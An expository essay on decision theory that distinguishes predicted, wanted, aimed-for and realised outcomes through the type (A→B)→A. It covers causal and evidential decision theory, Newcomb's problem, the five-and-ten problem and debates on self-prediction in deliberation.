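# Prediction-based choice in models of agency, and the gap between intended and realised outcomes

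## Actions, predictions and four kinds of outcome

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms or animals, choose and how they ought to choose. It commonly describes a choice in two steps. The agent predicts what each available action would bring about, and a rule then picks one action based on those predictions. Economists and game theorists use much the same model, and philosophers of action, who ask what it is to do something on purpose, debate many of the same cases. The outcome an agent gets can differ from the one it predicted, and neither has to match the one it wanted or the one it was aiming at. Everyday phrases such as "the intended result" tend to blur these differences.

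Take a commuter who has three ways of getting to work and picks whichever she predicts will be fastest.

| Action | Predicted time (minutes) | True time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 25 | 45 |
| Bus | 30 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 35 | 35 |

She takes the train, expecting to arrive in 25 minutes, but the journey lasts 45. Her predictions for the bus and the bicycle were exactly right, but they didn't help her because she used neither.

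### Reading the type (A→B)→A

A function of the form X→Y is a rule that assigns exactly one output in the set Y to each input in the set X. If A is the set of actions (train, bus, bicycle) and B is the set of outcomes (here, journey times), then each column of times in the table is a function of the form A→B. We call the column of predictions the prediction map, f, and the column of true times the true map, t. For example, f(train) = 25 and t(train) = 45.

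Some functions take other functions as their input. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a function Φ that takes any function g from real numbers to whole numbers and returns g(π). Φ(g) is 3 if g rounds every number down and 4 if g rounds every number up. Finding the maximum of a curve works the same way, with the entire curve as the input and a single height as the output.

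A choice rule is a higher-order function of this kind. It takes a prediction map as input and returns an action. If we call the rule k, its type (the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns) is (A→B)→A. The part in brackets is the input, a function from actions to outcomes, and the final A is the output, an action. The brackets are necessary because A→(B→A) would describe a function that takes an action and returns a function from outcomes to actions, which doesn't model choice. The rule also needs the whole column as its input, because the figure of 25 minutes alone isn't enough to tell that the train is the fastest option. Mathematicians call such a rule a selection function.

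For the commuter, k(f) is the train. Expressions built from k(f) read from the inside out:

- f(k(f)) is the prediction for the chosen action: f(train), or 25 minutes.
- t(k(f)) is what the chosen action in fact brings about: t(train), or 45 minutes.

The true map t appears only on the outside of the second expression, so it doesn't affect her choice. She would have boarded the train even if it actually took 90 minutes. The journey is 20 minutes worse than she predicted, which is called disappointment, and 15 minutes worse than the bus would have been, which is called regret.

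### Where the formulation came from

The formula became known as a description of agency through Scott Garrabrant's *(A → B) → A* (2018), a post of a few paragraphs on the forum LessWrong. Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, called (A→B)→A "the type of agency" and explained it as "doing things on purpose". He warned that the post was a rant and would contain errors. He said the arrows could stand for functions, as above, or for causes. On the causal reading, the fact that an action leads to a certain outcome causes the action.

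The commuter's case is awkward for the causal reading. The train does not get her to work in 25 minutes, so that cannot be what caused her to take it. She took it because she predicted that it would. Explaining an action by its real consequences, without mentioning the prediction, is harmless where predictions track the truth closely, but it fails exactly where f and t differ. The function reading handles her case easily, provided that the rule uses f.

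In the comments beneath the post, one reader named the rule k and pointed out that any such rule yields a second function, which takes the prediction map f and returns f(k(f)). The thread contains three descriptions of f(k(f)): what the agent ends up making happen, its preferred outcome, and the outcome it is aiming at. The last came from a commenter who introduced the true map t and distinguished f(k(f)), the outcome aimed at, from t(k(f)), the outcome the agent eventually gets. This distinction rules out the first description, since the commuter does not make a 25-minute journey happen.

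People predict many things that they do not aim at, and they sometimes aim at things that they do not predict. The commenter's two expressions distinguish the prediction from the result, but they do not specify which part of the prediction, if any, was the point of the action.

Formal work often deliberately treats f and t as the same function. Hedges and colleagues, for example, describe an agent's situation with a single function from moves to outcomes, which gives both the information the agent considers and the results that will follow. This simplification is sensible for their purpose of describing goals more flexibly than standard economics does, but it means that an agent in their basic set-up cannot be mistaken about what its moves will do.

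### Wanted, predicted, aimed-for and realised outcomes

An agent's wanted outcomes are those it counts as good in a given situation, whether or not any action leads to them. Hedges and colleagues represent them with a quantifier, a function that takes the whole situation and returns the set of good outcomes. In their example, an agent would count receiving a million dollars as a good outcome, but none of the available moves leads to it. The commuter might likewise want to be at her desk in ten minutes, but no row of the table has that outcome, and she still has to choose a row. They call a quantifier realistic if, whenever it returns any good outcomes, at least one of them is attainable. Picking the best of a finite list of options always meets this condition, because "best" then means best among the available options.

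In this scheme, wants belong in the choice rule and should not affect the prediction map. Wanting a ten-minute journey should not shorten any of the times in the predicted column. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (2026), an essay that cites Garrabrant's post, argues that people often break this rule by refusing to think through futures they dislike and treating them as improbable, and are then unprepared when one arrives. The essay draws on its author's introspection and observation of other people, not on experiments, so it is better taken as a plausible warning than as a finding about how minds work.

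The predicted outcome, f(k(f)), is everything the agent expects from the action it chooses. In the table this is a single number, but most predictions have several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. If she takes it, she expects to stay dry but also to be encumbered by an unwieldy umbrella. She takes it in order to stay dry, so staying dry is the aimed-for outcome, the part of the prediction she acts to bring about. The burden of carrying the umbrella is a foreseen side effect.

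In the umbrella case the aim is one part of the prediction, but an aim can also lie outside the prediction. A basketball player who throws from the halfway line as time runs out aims at the basket but expects to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a man writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, trying to make ten copies at once. He may well be making all ten, and making them intentionally, while knowing only that he is trying to.

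It is less clear how unlikely a result can be and still count as intended. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that few philosophers would say that people who put their chance of winning a lottery at about one in a million intend to win it, however much they want to. Whether such people "aim" to win depends partly on how closely one ties aiming to intention, and ordinary usage does not settle this.

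The realised outcome, t(k(f)), is what the chosen action actually brings about. It can differ from what the agent wanted, predicted and aimed at, even when those three agree. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who intends to walk home by the shortest possible route but has taken a wrong turn. This person wanted, expected and aimed at a short walk, but takes a longer one. The commuter's case is similar, with a faulty estimate in place of the wrong turn.

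The intended outcome can also happen by accident, without the choice having worked. For example, someone might intend to skip breakfast and then forget about breakfast. Comparing only the intended and realised outcomes would count this as a success. To tell it apart from an ordinary success, we have to know how the outcome came about.

### Utility, expected value and causal models

For the commuter, a shorter journey is a better outcome, but most outcomes have no ready-made measure like journey time. Decision theorists therefore assign each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. Utility need not be money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper could not, because the same sums are worth different amounts to each. Utility need not be selfish either.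 If a person would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, the gift has the higher utility for that person.

Expected value is an average that weights each possible result by its probability. When the results are utilities, the average is the expected utility of an act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome)

In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so under the theory the agent should take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the order of preference the same. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility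 of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the agent should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

The word "expected" can mislead here, because an expected value may never occur. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, but its actual utility is either 0 or 10. Suppose, in a variation on the commuter's case, that the train takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth. Its expected time is 25 minutes. If a commuter knew these probabilities and travelled on a bad day, her journey would take 45 minutes longer than the average, but her prediction would still have been correct. The notation f and t can represent such cases if each "outcome" in B is a set of possibilities with their probabilities. A single bad result is then weak evidence that f was wrong.

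A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that state how each depends on its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other causes take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

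With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, Meat cooked is 3 (well done). An intervention sets a variable from outside. Setting the flame to low means replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only variables downstream of it. Intervening therefore differs from observing. *Causal Reasoning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a person who infers that someone is home from seeing the lights on, but would not infer this after switching the lights on themselves.

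Such a model can generate a prediction map, f. A cook who believes that the gas is connected can set the knob in the model to each position in turn and compute the results, which are raw, rare, medium and well done. If the gas is in fact disconnected, the same equations give the actual map, t, in which the meat is raw at every setting. A cook who wants the meat well done turns the knob to 3 and gets raw meat because the belief about the gas is false, even though every equation in the model is correct.

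## What it means to predict an outcome for each action

In the commuter's case, the prediction map is a column of three journey times given in the example. Decision theorists have two main accounts of where such a map comes from. Leonard Savage and David Lewis start with ways the world might be, each of which determines what every action would lead to. Richard Jeffrey asks how likely each outcome is given that the agent performs a particular action. The accounts agree in most everyday cases. Where they disagree, two agents who use different accounts can choose differently even if they want the same things and follow the same choice rule.

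### States of the world as maps from actions to outcomes

Savage set out his theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, he separated outcomes, which are the good or bad things that matter to the agent, from states, which are features of the world that she cannot control and is uncertain about. An act is a function from states to outcomes. The umbrella example has two acts and two states, and the numbers below are the utilities of the outcomes:

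| Act | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 |

Each row is an act in Savage's sense, since it gives an outcome for every state. Each column gives an outcome for every action, so it has the form of a prediction map. Someone unsure about the weather is therefore unsure which of two prediction maps is correct.

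*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) builds a general theory of agents on tables like this one. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world. In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway at 5 in any weather. Once we fix the weather, we have a map from roads to values. The highway has the higher value in the map for rain, and the seaside road has the higher value in the map for sunshine.

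Savage's formula for expected utility is:

EU(act) = sum over states of (probability of the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state)

The probability of each state is the same in every row. This is a fair way to compare acts only if the choice of act has no bearing on which state holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. If she enjoys smoking and uses different life spans as the states, smoking will look better than quitting in every column, because the table leaves out the effect of smoking on how long she lives. Savage's theory needs states that describe how her body would react to smoking, such as "smoking would shorten her life by ten years" or "smoking would make no difference". Each of these states is a map from her actions to her life span.

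The theory also requires far more acts than anyone could perform. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they reveal both her probabilities and her utilities. The proof assumes that she has preferences over every possible function from states to outcomes, including a stroll that leaves her wet and miserable whether or not it rains. A choice rule doesn't need such acts, because it only has to compare the available actions.

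In 1981 Lewis made the maps explicit. He used the term "dependency hypothesis" for a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. She may be unsure which hypothesis is true, so she gives each one a probability and evaluates an act as follows:

U(act) = sum over hypotheses of (probability of the hypothesis × value of the act if the hypothesis is true)

Lewis's formula has the same form as Savage's, with dependency hypotheses as the states. Savage left it to the person drawing up the table to find states that don't depend on the acts, whereas Lewis specified what kind of states to use.

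### Outcomes conditional on acts

Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, which are things that can be true or false. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases. Jeffrey evaluates an act with the expected utility formula given earlier, which weights each outcome by its probability given the act.

The probabilities now vary from act to act. The smoker gives a long life one probability supposing she smokes and another supposing she quits, so she can use life spans directly instead of finding states that are independent of her choice.

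The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions two advantages of this approach. The approach avoids the notion of causation, which many philosophers consider ill-defined and which Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from philosophy. It also evaluates acts in the same way as any other proposition, so it needs no special formula for them. A drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the agent seems to assess her own options as a third person might.

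The probability of an outcome given an act measures how strongly the act indicates the outcome, which can differ from how strongly the act promotes it. Causal decision theory, a family of theories that includes Lewis's, considers only how strongly the act promotes the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as treating the dependence of outcomes on options as causal rather than merely evidential. Philosophers usually call the approach based on Jeffrey's formula evidential decision theory.

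### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two approaches disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both boxes. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

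| Action | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let utility equal money. On the conditional reading, the probability that the opaque box is full depends on which row we are evaluating:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

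An agent who maximises this quantity takes one box. With these prizes, that is true for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%, not only for 99%.

On the causal reading, the agent's choice cannot affect what is already in the box. If p is her probability that it is full, the calculation is:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever the value of p, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. An agent who maximises this quantity takes both.

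The theories all choose the action with the highest expected value, but they differ in how they predict each action's outcome. In Newcomb's problem, people who favour taking one box point out that nearly everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. People who favour taking both reply that the predictor has rewarded a certain kind of person, and that everyone who took one box could still have had another $1,000 by taking both.

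The two sides largely agree about what will happen to any particular agent. Suppose an agent is sure she will take both boxes, and so thinks there is a 1% chance that the opaque box is full. Her causal map gives $11,000 for taking both boxes and $10,000 for taking one, while her conditional map gives $11,000 for both and $990,000 for one. The maps differ only on taking one box, the action she won't take, where the gap is $980,000.

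This also affects how we measure regret. On the causal reading, someone who takes one box and finds a million dollars has a regret of $1,000.

### Two ways to add uncertainty

An agent who is unsure what will happen can represent her uncertainty in two ways. She can assign each action its own probability distribution over outcomes, as in "the train has a 90% chance of taking 20 minutes". This is a function of type A→Δ(B), where Δ(B) is the set of probability distributions over outcomes. Alternatively, she can have a probability distribution over complete maps from actions to outcomes, which has type Δ(A→B), as she does when she is unsure which column of a table is correct.

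Bets on a single coin toss show the difference. Suppose someone can choose a red ticket, a blue ticket or $4 in cash. The red ticket pays $10 if the coin lands heads. The blue ticket also pays $10 on heads in the matching version, but on tails in the opposite version.

| Action | Matching, heads | Matching, tails | Opposite, heads | Opposite, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
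| Blue ticket | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Cash | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |

In both versions, each ticket has a 50% chance of paying $10, and the $4 in cash is certain. The function from actions to distributions is therefore the same. Each ticket has an expected value of $5, so someone who maximises expected value picks a ticket and doesn't need to know which version she is in.

A person who avoids large regrets by picking the action whose worst possible regret is smallest does need to know which version she faces. In the matching version, the worst regret with a ticket is $4, when the coin lands tails and she could have had the cash. The worst regret with the cash is $6, when the coin lands heads, so she picks a ticket. In the opposite version, one ticket wins whenever the other loses, so the worst regret with either ticket is $10. The worst regret with the cash is still $6, so she takes the cash.

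Her choice changes because the outcomes of different actions now go together differently, even though each action's own chances are the same. Only a distribution over complete maps can represent this change. From that distribution, we can work out the chance of each outcome for an action by adding up the probabilities of the maps that assign that outcome to the action. But we can't recover the distribution over maps from the separate distributions for each action, because those are the same in the matching and opposite versions.

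Minimising average regret doesn't require the extra information. It always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value, because the average value of the best available outcome is the same whichever action the agent picks. The extra information matters for rules that give special weight to large regrets.

Lewis's formula starts from a distribution over dependency hypotheses, so it can represent how the outcomes of different actions are correlated. Jeffrey's conditional probabilities give only a separate distribution over outcomes for each action. However, Lewis did not assume that every hypothesis settles a single outcome for every action. Suppose someone will toss a coin only if the agent agrees to bet on it, and she declines. The coin would have had a 50% chance of landing heads, but there may be no fact about how it would have landed. In that case there is also no fact about how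 much she should regret declining.

### The outcome of an action the agent does not take

An agent performs only one of the actions available to her, so she never observes the outcomes that the true map gives for the others. This seems harmless in the case of the commuter who took the train, because we can easily imagine her catching the bus, which would have taken 30 minutes. But it is surprisingly hard to state a general rule for working out such facts when the agent is part of the world she is reasoning about.

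*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problem of predicting an outcome for each action, as part of a research programme on designing AI systems that pursue goals in the real world. It contrasts this problem with playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to images on a screen, so choosing well means finding the input with the best output. An agent that is part of its environment isn't given such a function. Its choice of action is itself a fact about the environment, and if the agent knows enough about itself, it may be able to work out that fact in advance.

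Conditional probabilities then run into trouble. The standard definition is:

P(outcome given act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

If the agent is certain that it won't perform the action, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so the fraction is undefined and the agent has no prediction for that action.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can end up with something worse, which is a prediction that is useless but provable. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all that matters is how much money it gets. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its "universe", a second program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent works as follows:

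- It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
- Otherwise, it takes the $10.

If the agent's search for proofs is long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because taking the $10 pays $10, so one would expect the agent never to find a proof that the $5 is better.

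The reason involves two facts about logic. The first is that "if X, then Y" counts as true in standard logic whenever X is false, whatever Y is. The second is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

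1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The agent searches for long enough to find it.
2. The proof gives x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" has a false condition and counts as true.
5. Both halves of P are therefore true. This shows that if there is a proof of P, then P is true.
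6. The agent can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, because it knows both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error. Given that the agent takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" are both true, and neither describes what would have happened if it had taken the $10. The agent's predictions are f($5) = 5 and f($10) = 0, while the true outcomes are t($5) = 5 and t($10) = 10. The agent applies its choice rule correctly to f and gets what it predicted, so its disappointment is zero, but its regret is $5. Nothing it observes contradicts its prediction about the $10. This problem also affects agents that learn from experience.

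Demski and Garrabrant admit that this version is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and takes the $10 only by default. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions lead to and then takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the universe becomes more complicated, while genuine proofs get longer. In a universe that is hard enough to predict, the agent therefore finds a spurious proof first.

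No real agent can be entirely sure what it will do. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but it doesn't make them sensible. Suppose that an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then predicts that turning right would go badly, because it would be malfunctioning. If it turns left because of that prediction, its reasoning has gone wrong.

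A better remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. This works in many cases, but taking an action unpredictably can have different results from taking it as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals habitually won't get the job.

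The intervention method from the gas grill example gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. If we set the agent's action to 10 and leave the rest of the universe alone, the agent gets $10. But this method only works once someone has decided which part of the universe is the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant consider that decision to be most of the difficulty. It is easy for a person who sets up the problem from outside, but harder for an agent inside a world that may contain copies or accurate models of it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, replacing the agent's choice but not the prediction supports taking both boxes, while replacing the choice together with the predictor's model of it supports taking one.

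People rarely have trouble taking the larger bill. If asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but they would still see that the $5 is worse. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we don't yet know how to formalise. They do not predict that intelligent machines will lose money in this way.

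### Whether agents can predict their own choices

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that someone who is still deciding between red and white wine cannot reasonably think she is 70% likely to choose the red. Isaac Levi later gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak form of the view, in which a deliberating agent cannot assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options, from a strong form, in which she cannot assign them any probabilities at all.

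A prediction map of type A→Δ(B) doesn't require an agent to predict her own choice, whether or not the strong form is true. The strong form appears to threaten Jeffrey's theory because the standard definition of a conditional probability divides by the probability of the act. But Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have a probability for each outcome given each act without having probabilities for the acts themselves. Alan Hájek rejects the strong form in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), but he also prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Levi agrees in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that theories that treat them this way survive his argument.

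But an agent's other beliefs can commit her to a probability for her own choice. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem accepts that the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions: 99% of people who take one box find it full, and 99% of full boxes belong to people who take one box, with the same figures for people who take both and for empty boxes. The rules of probability then imply that her chance of taking one box is exactly 50%. For reasons like this, Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. But the calculation that gives $990,000 and $11,000 uses only the probability of a full box given each choice. If the story supplies those figures directly, as the version above does, the agent can do the calculation without assigning a probability to her own choice.

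Spohn's best-known argument for the strong form relies on betting. Many theorists measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose option A is worth 4 units less to an agent than option B. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. She can take the bet, do A and gain 5, which is more than the 4 she loses by choosing A over B. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but would gain her only 2, so she should turn it down. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, so no odds can measure her probability of doing A.

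Rabinowicz accepts that people have no betting odds for their own current options, but he denies that they therefore have no probabilities. Bets are a poor measure of a person's probabilities whenever offering the bet changes the chances of the event. Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the excitement would keep him awake. This reply is convincing because the lack of betting odds shows a limit of betting as a measure of belief, without settling whether the belief exists.

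Levi also uses a bet to argue against assigning probabilities to one's own options. Suppose that an agent does assign them, prefers option a to option b, and can bet on which one she will choose. She can bet on a and then choose a, so she can't lose at any price up to the full prize. If her betting odds equal her probabilities, she must be certain that she will choose a. Levi also holds that an option isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't take it, so a is her only available option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so rational agents would never have a worse option to reject, and principles of rational choice would have no use.

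Levi's critics question several steps of his argument. Hájek notes that a rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, and that even if she is certain, she may need time to work out which choice is rational. He also objects to Levi's notion of availability. A diner who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white. If "available" means "within her power", the argument fails, because certainty about her choice doesn't remove any options. The argument therefore depends on Levi's own definition of availability, which a defender of self-prediction need not accept. Levi himself says that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting odds, and that assigning probabilities to one's options is useless in deliberation rather than incoherent.

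Spohn, too, argued that the probabilities of a decision-maker's own acts are useless. A decision-maker, he wrote, "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". The argument is serious because it fits most choices. For example, the probability that the commuter will take the train does not affect how fast the train is.

Rabinowicz and Hájek both discuss exceptions, in which an agent's likely choice is evidence about the state of the world. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death is waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death has reliably predicted where he will go. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better Aleppo looks. If he starts leaning towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better for the same reason. On Lewis's approach, he needs probabilities for where Death is, and these depend on how likely he thinks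 he is to go to each city. Brian Skyrms's 1990 model treats this back-and-forth as deliberation itself. The agent starts with probabilities for her options, calculates their expected utilities, raises the probabilities of the better ones and repeats.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower version of the ban. They imagine a bed and breakfast host who asks a guest whether she will have toast today and whether she expects to order it. While the guest is still deciding, she can answer the second question only by considering whether to have toast, which is the same as answering the first. On their view, a deliberating agent can know what she will do by deciding, but she can't treat her choice as something to forecast from evidence about herself. They think much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "deliberation", "agent" and "credence" (a degree of belief).

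Liu and Price also answer Hájek's objection that it is strange for an agent's probabilities for her options to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops. They compare this to an airport arrivals board, which shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. The comparison shows that such gaps can be harmless, but not that they must occur, since a person can remember how she usually chooses while she deliberates.

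Later work has mostly moved away from a complete ban. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova's reply to Hájek, accepts that some of the arguments he attacks fail but argues that he overlooks the best one. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that agents may sometimes use predictions about themselves when they deliberate. It also takes seriously the worry that someone who treats her own likely choice as a fact to deal with may fail to acknowledge that the choice is hers.

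According to Liu and Price, James Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to conclude that one should do something merely because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. This is the most defensible part of Spohn and Levi's position, and Joyce accepts it even though he thinks agents can assign probabilities to their own acts. The claim is compatible with Death in Damascus, where the man's likely choice matters only as evidence of where Death is. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes a similar mistake when it rejects the $10 solely on the basis of a statement that is true because it takes the $5.

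## The choice rule that turns predictions into an action

Evidential and causal decision theory share a choice rule but use different prediction maps. One can also keep the map fixed and change the rule. For example, a commuter might take any option that gets her to work on time, or always take the second-fastest. The mathematics for comparing such rules came from logic and computer science.

In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction*, Escardó and Oliva (2009) pair selection functions with quantifiers. For a set of moves X and a set of outcomes R, a selection function has type (X→R)→X. Their quantifiers have type (X→R)→R and return a single outcome instead of a set.

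For the commuter's predictions of 25, 30 and 35 minutes, "the shortest time" is a quantifier that returns 25 minutes, and "the option with the shortest time" is a selection function that returns the train. The two fit together, because looking up the train in the map gives 25 minutes. In general, k is a selection function for the quantifier φ if, for every map f:

φ(f) = f(k(f))

Every choice rule therefore has a matching quantifier, but some quantifiers, such as "the average time", have no matching choice rule. The commuter's average is 30 minutes, which happens to be her predicted time for the bus. If she predicted 33 minutes for the bus, the average would be 31, and none of her options would have a predicted time of 31 minutes.

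The name "quantifier" comes from logic, where "everyone" and "someone" turn a statement about each person into a single true or false answer. If f records whether each customer in a pub is drinking, a selection function for "everyone is drinking" picks a customer who isn't drinking if there is one, and any customer otherwise. The chosen customer is then drinking exactly when everyone is.

### When a rule attains what the agent wants

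Several actions can tie for best, and an agent can be content with more than one outcome. Hedges and colleagues therefore let both the choice rule and the quantifier return sets. If P(X) is the set of all subsets of X, a choice rule has type (X→R)→P(X) and returns the actions the agent finds acceptable. A quantifier has type (X→R)→P(R) and returns the outcomes the agent wants.

A rule k attains a quantifier φ if, for every map f and every action x:

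if x is in k(f), then f(x) is in φ(f)

In other words, the rule accepts only actions whose predicted outcomes are wanted. Hedges and colleagues also require the rule to accept at least one action in every situation. Otherwise, a rule that never accepted anything would attain every quantifier.

No choice rule attains the quantifier of the agent who wants a million dollars, because none of the agent's moves leads to an outcome it wants. If the agent settles for the most money on offer, it is using a different quantifier, which a rule can attain.

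Attainment depends only on the prediction map f, so the commuter's rule attains "the fastest option" even though her train turns out to be the slowest.

### Five rules on one table

In this example, a committee member votes first, and in public, on which of four candidates should win a prize. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates a win for Ana at 10, Ben at 8, Cho at 6 and Dev at 3. Her colleagues often react against her, so a vote for one candidate may help another. The table shows two prediction maps she might have, with her rating of each winner in brackets.

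| Her vote | Winner on the first map | Winner on the second map |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dev (3) | Cho (6) |
| Ben | Cho (6) | Ben (8) |
| Cho | Ben (8) | Dev (3) |
| Dev | Dev (3) | Dev (3) |

She would most like Ana to win, but no vote brings this about on either map. Here are five rules she could use:

- **Maximising** accepts the votes that lead to the winner she rates highest among the possible winners.
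- **Satisficing**, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any vote whose result is good enough. We set the bar at a rating of 5.
- **Beating a default** accepts any vote whose result she likes better than the result of some fixed action. We take voting for Ana as the default.
- **Second best** accepts the votes that lead to the winner she rates second highest among the possible winners.
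- **The fixed-point rule** accepts any vote for a candidate who then wins. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, and here it is a vote for Ben that makes Ben the winner, for example.

| Rule | Votes accepted on the first map | Votes accepted on the second map |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Cho (Ben wins) | Ben (Ben wins) |
| Satisficing | Ben (Cho wins), Cho (Ben wins) | Ana (Cho wins), Ben (Ben wins) |
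| Beating a default | Ben (Cho wins), Cho (Ben wins) | Ben (Ben wins) |
| Second best | Ben (Cho wins) | Ana (Cho wins) |
| Fixed point | Dev (Dev wins) | Ben (Ben wins), Dev (Dev wins) |

Some of these rules need a fallback. As stated, they accept no action if no result reaches the satisficer's threshold or no vote matches the winner. Hedges and colleagues complete the fixed-point rule by letting the agent accept every action when it would otherwise accept none.

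They illustrate the second-best rule, which may look perverse for an election, with a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. Their fixed-point agent is a judge in a contest who has no favourite and only wants to have supported the winner. They call this judge Keynesian, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to guessing which faces would win a beauty contest.

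Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, describe a different kind of satisficer, which has an ideal move in mind and accepts any outcome close enough to the outcome of that move. A rule that always returns the ideal move will always get an acceptable outcome without using the predictions. An agent can therefore get the outcomes it wants without predicting anything, if what it wants is defined by what a particular action leads to.

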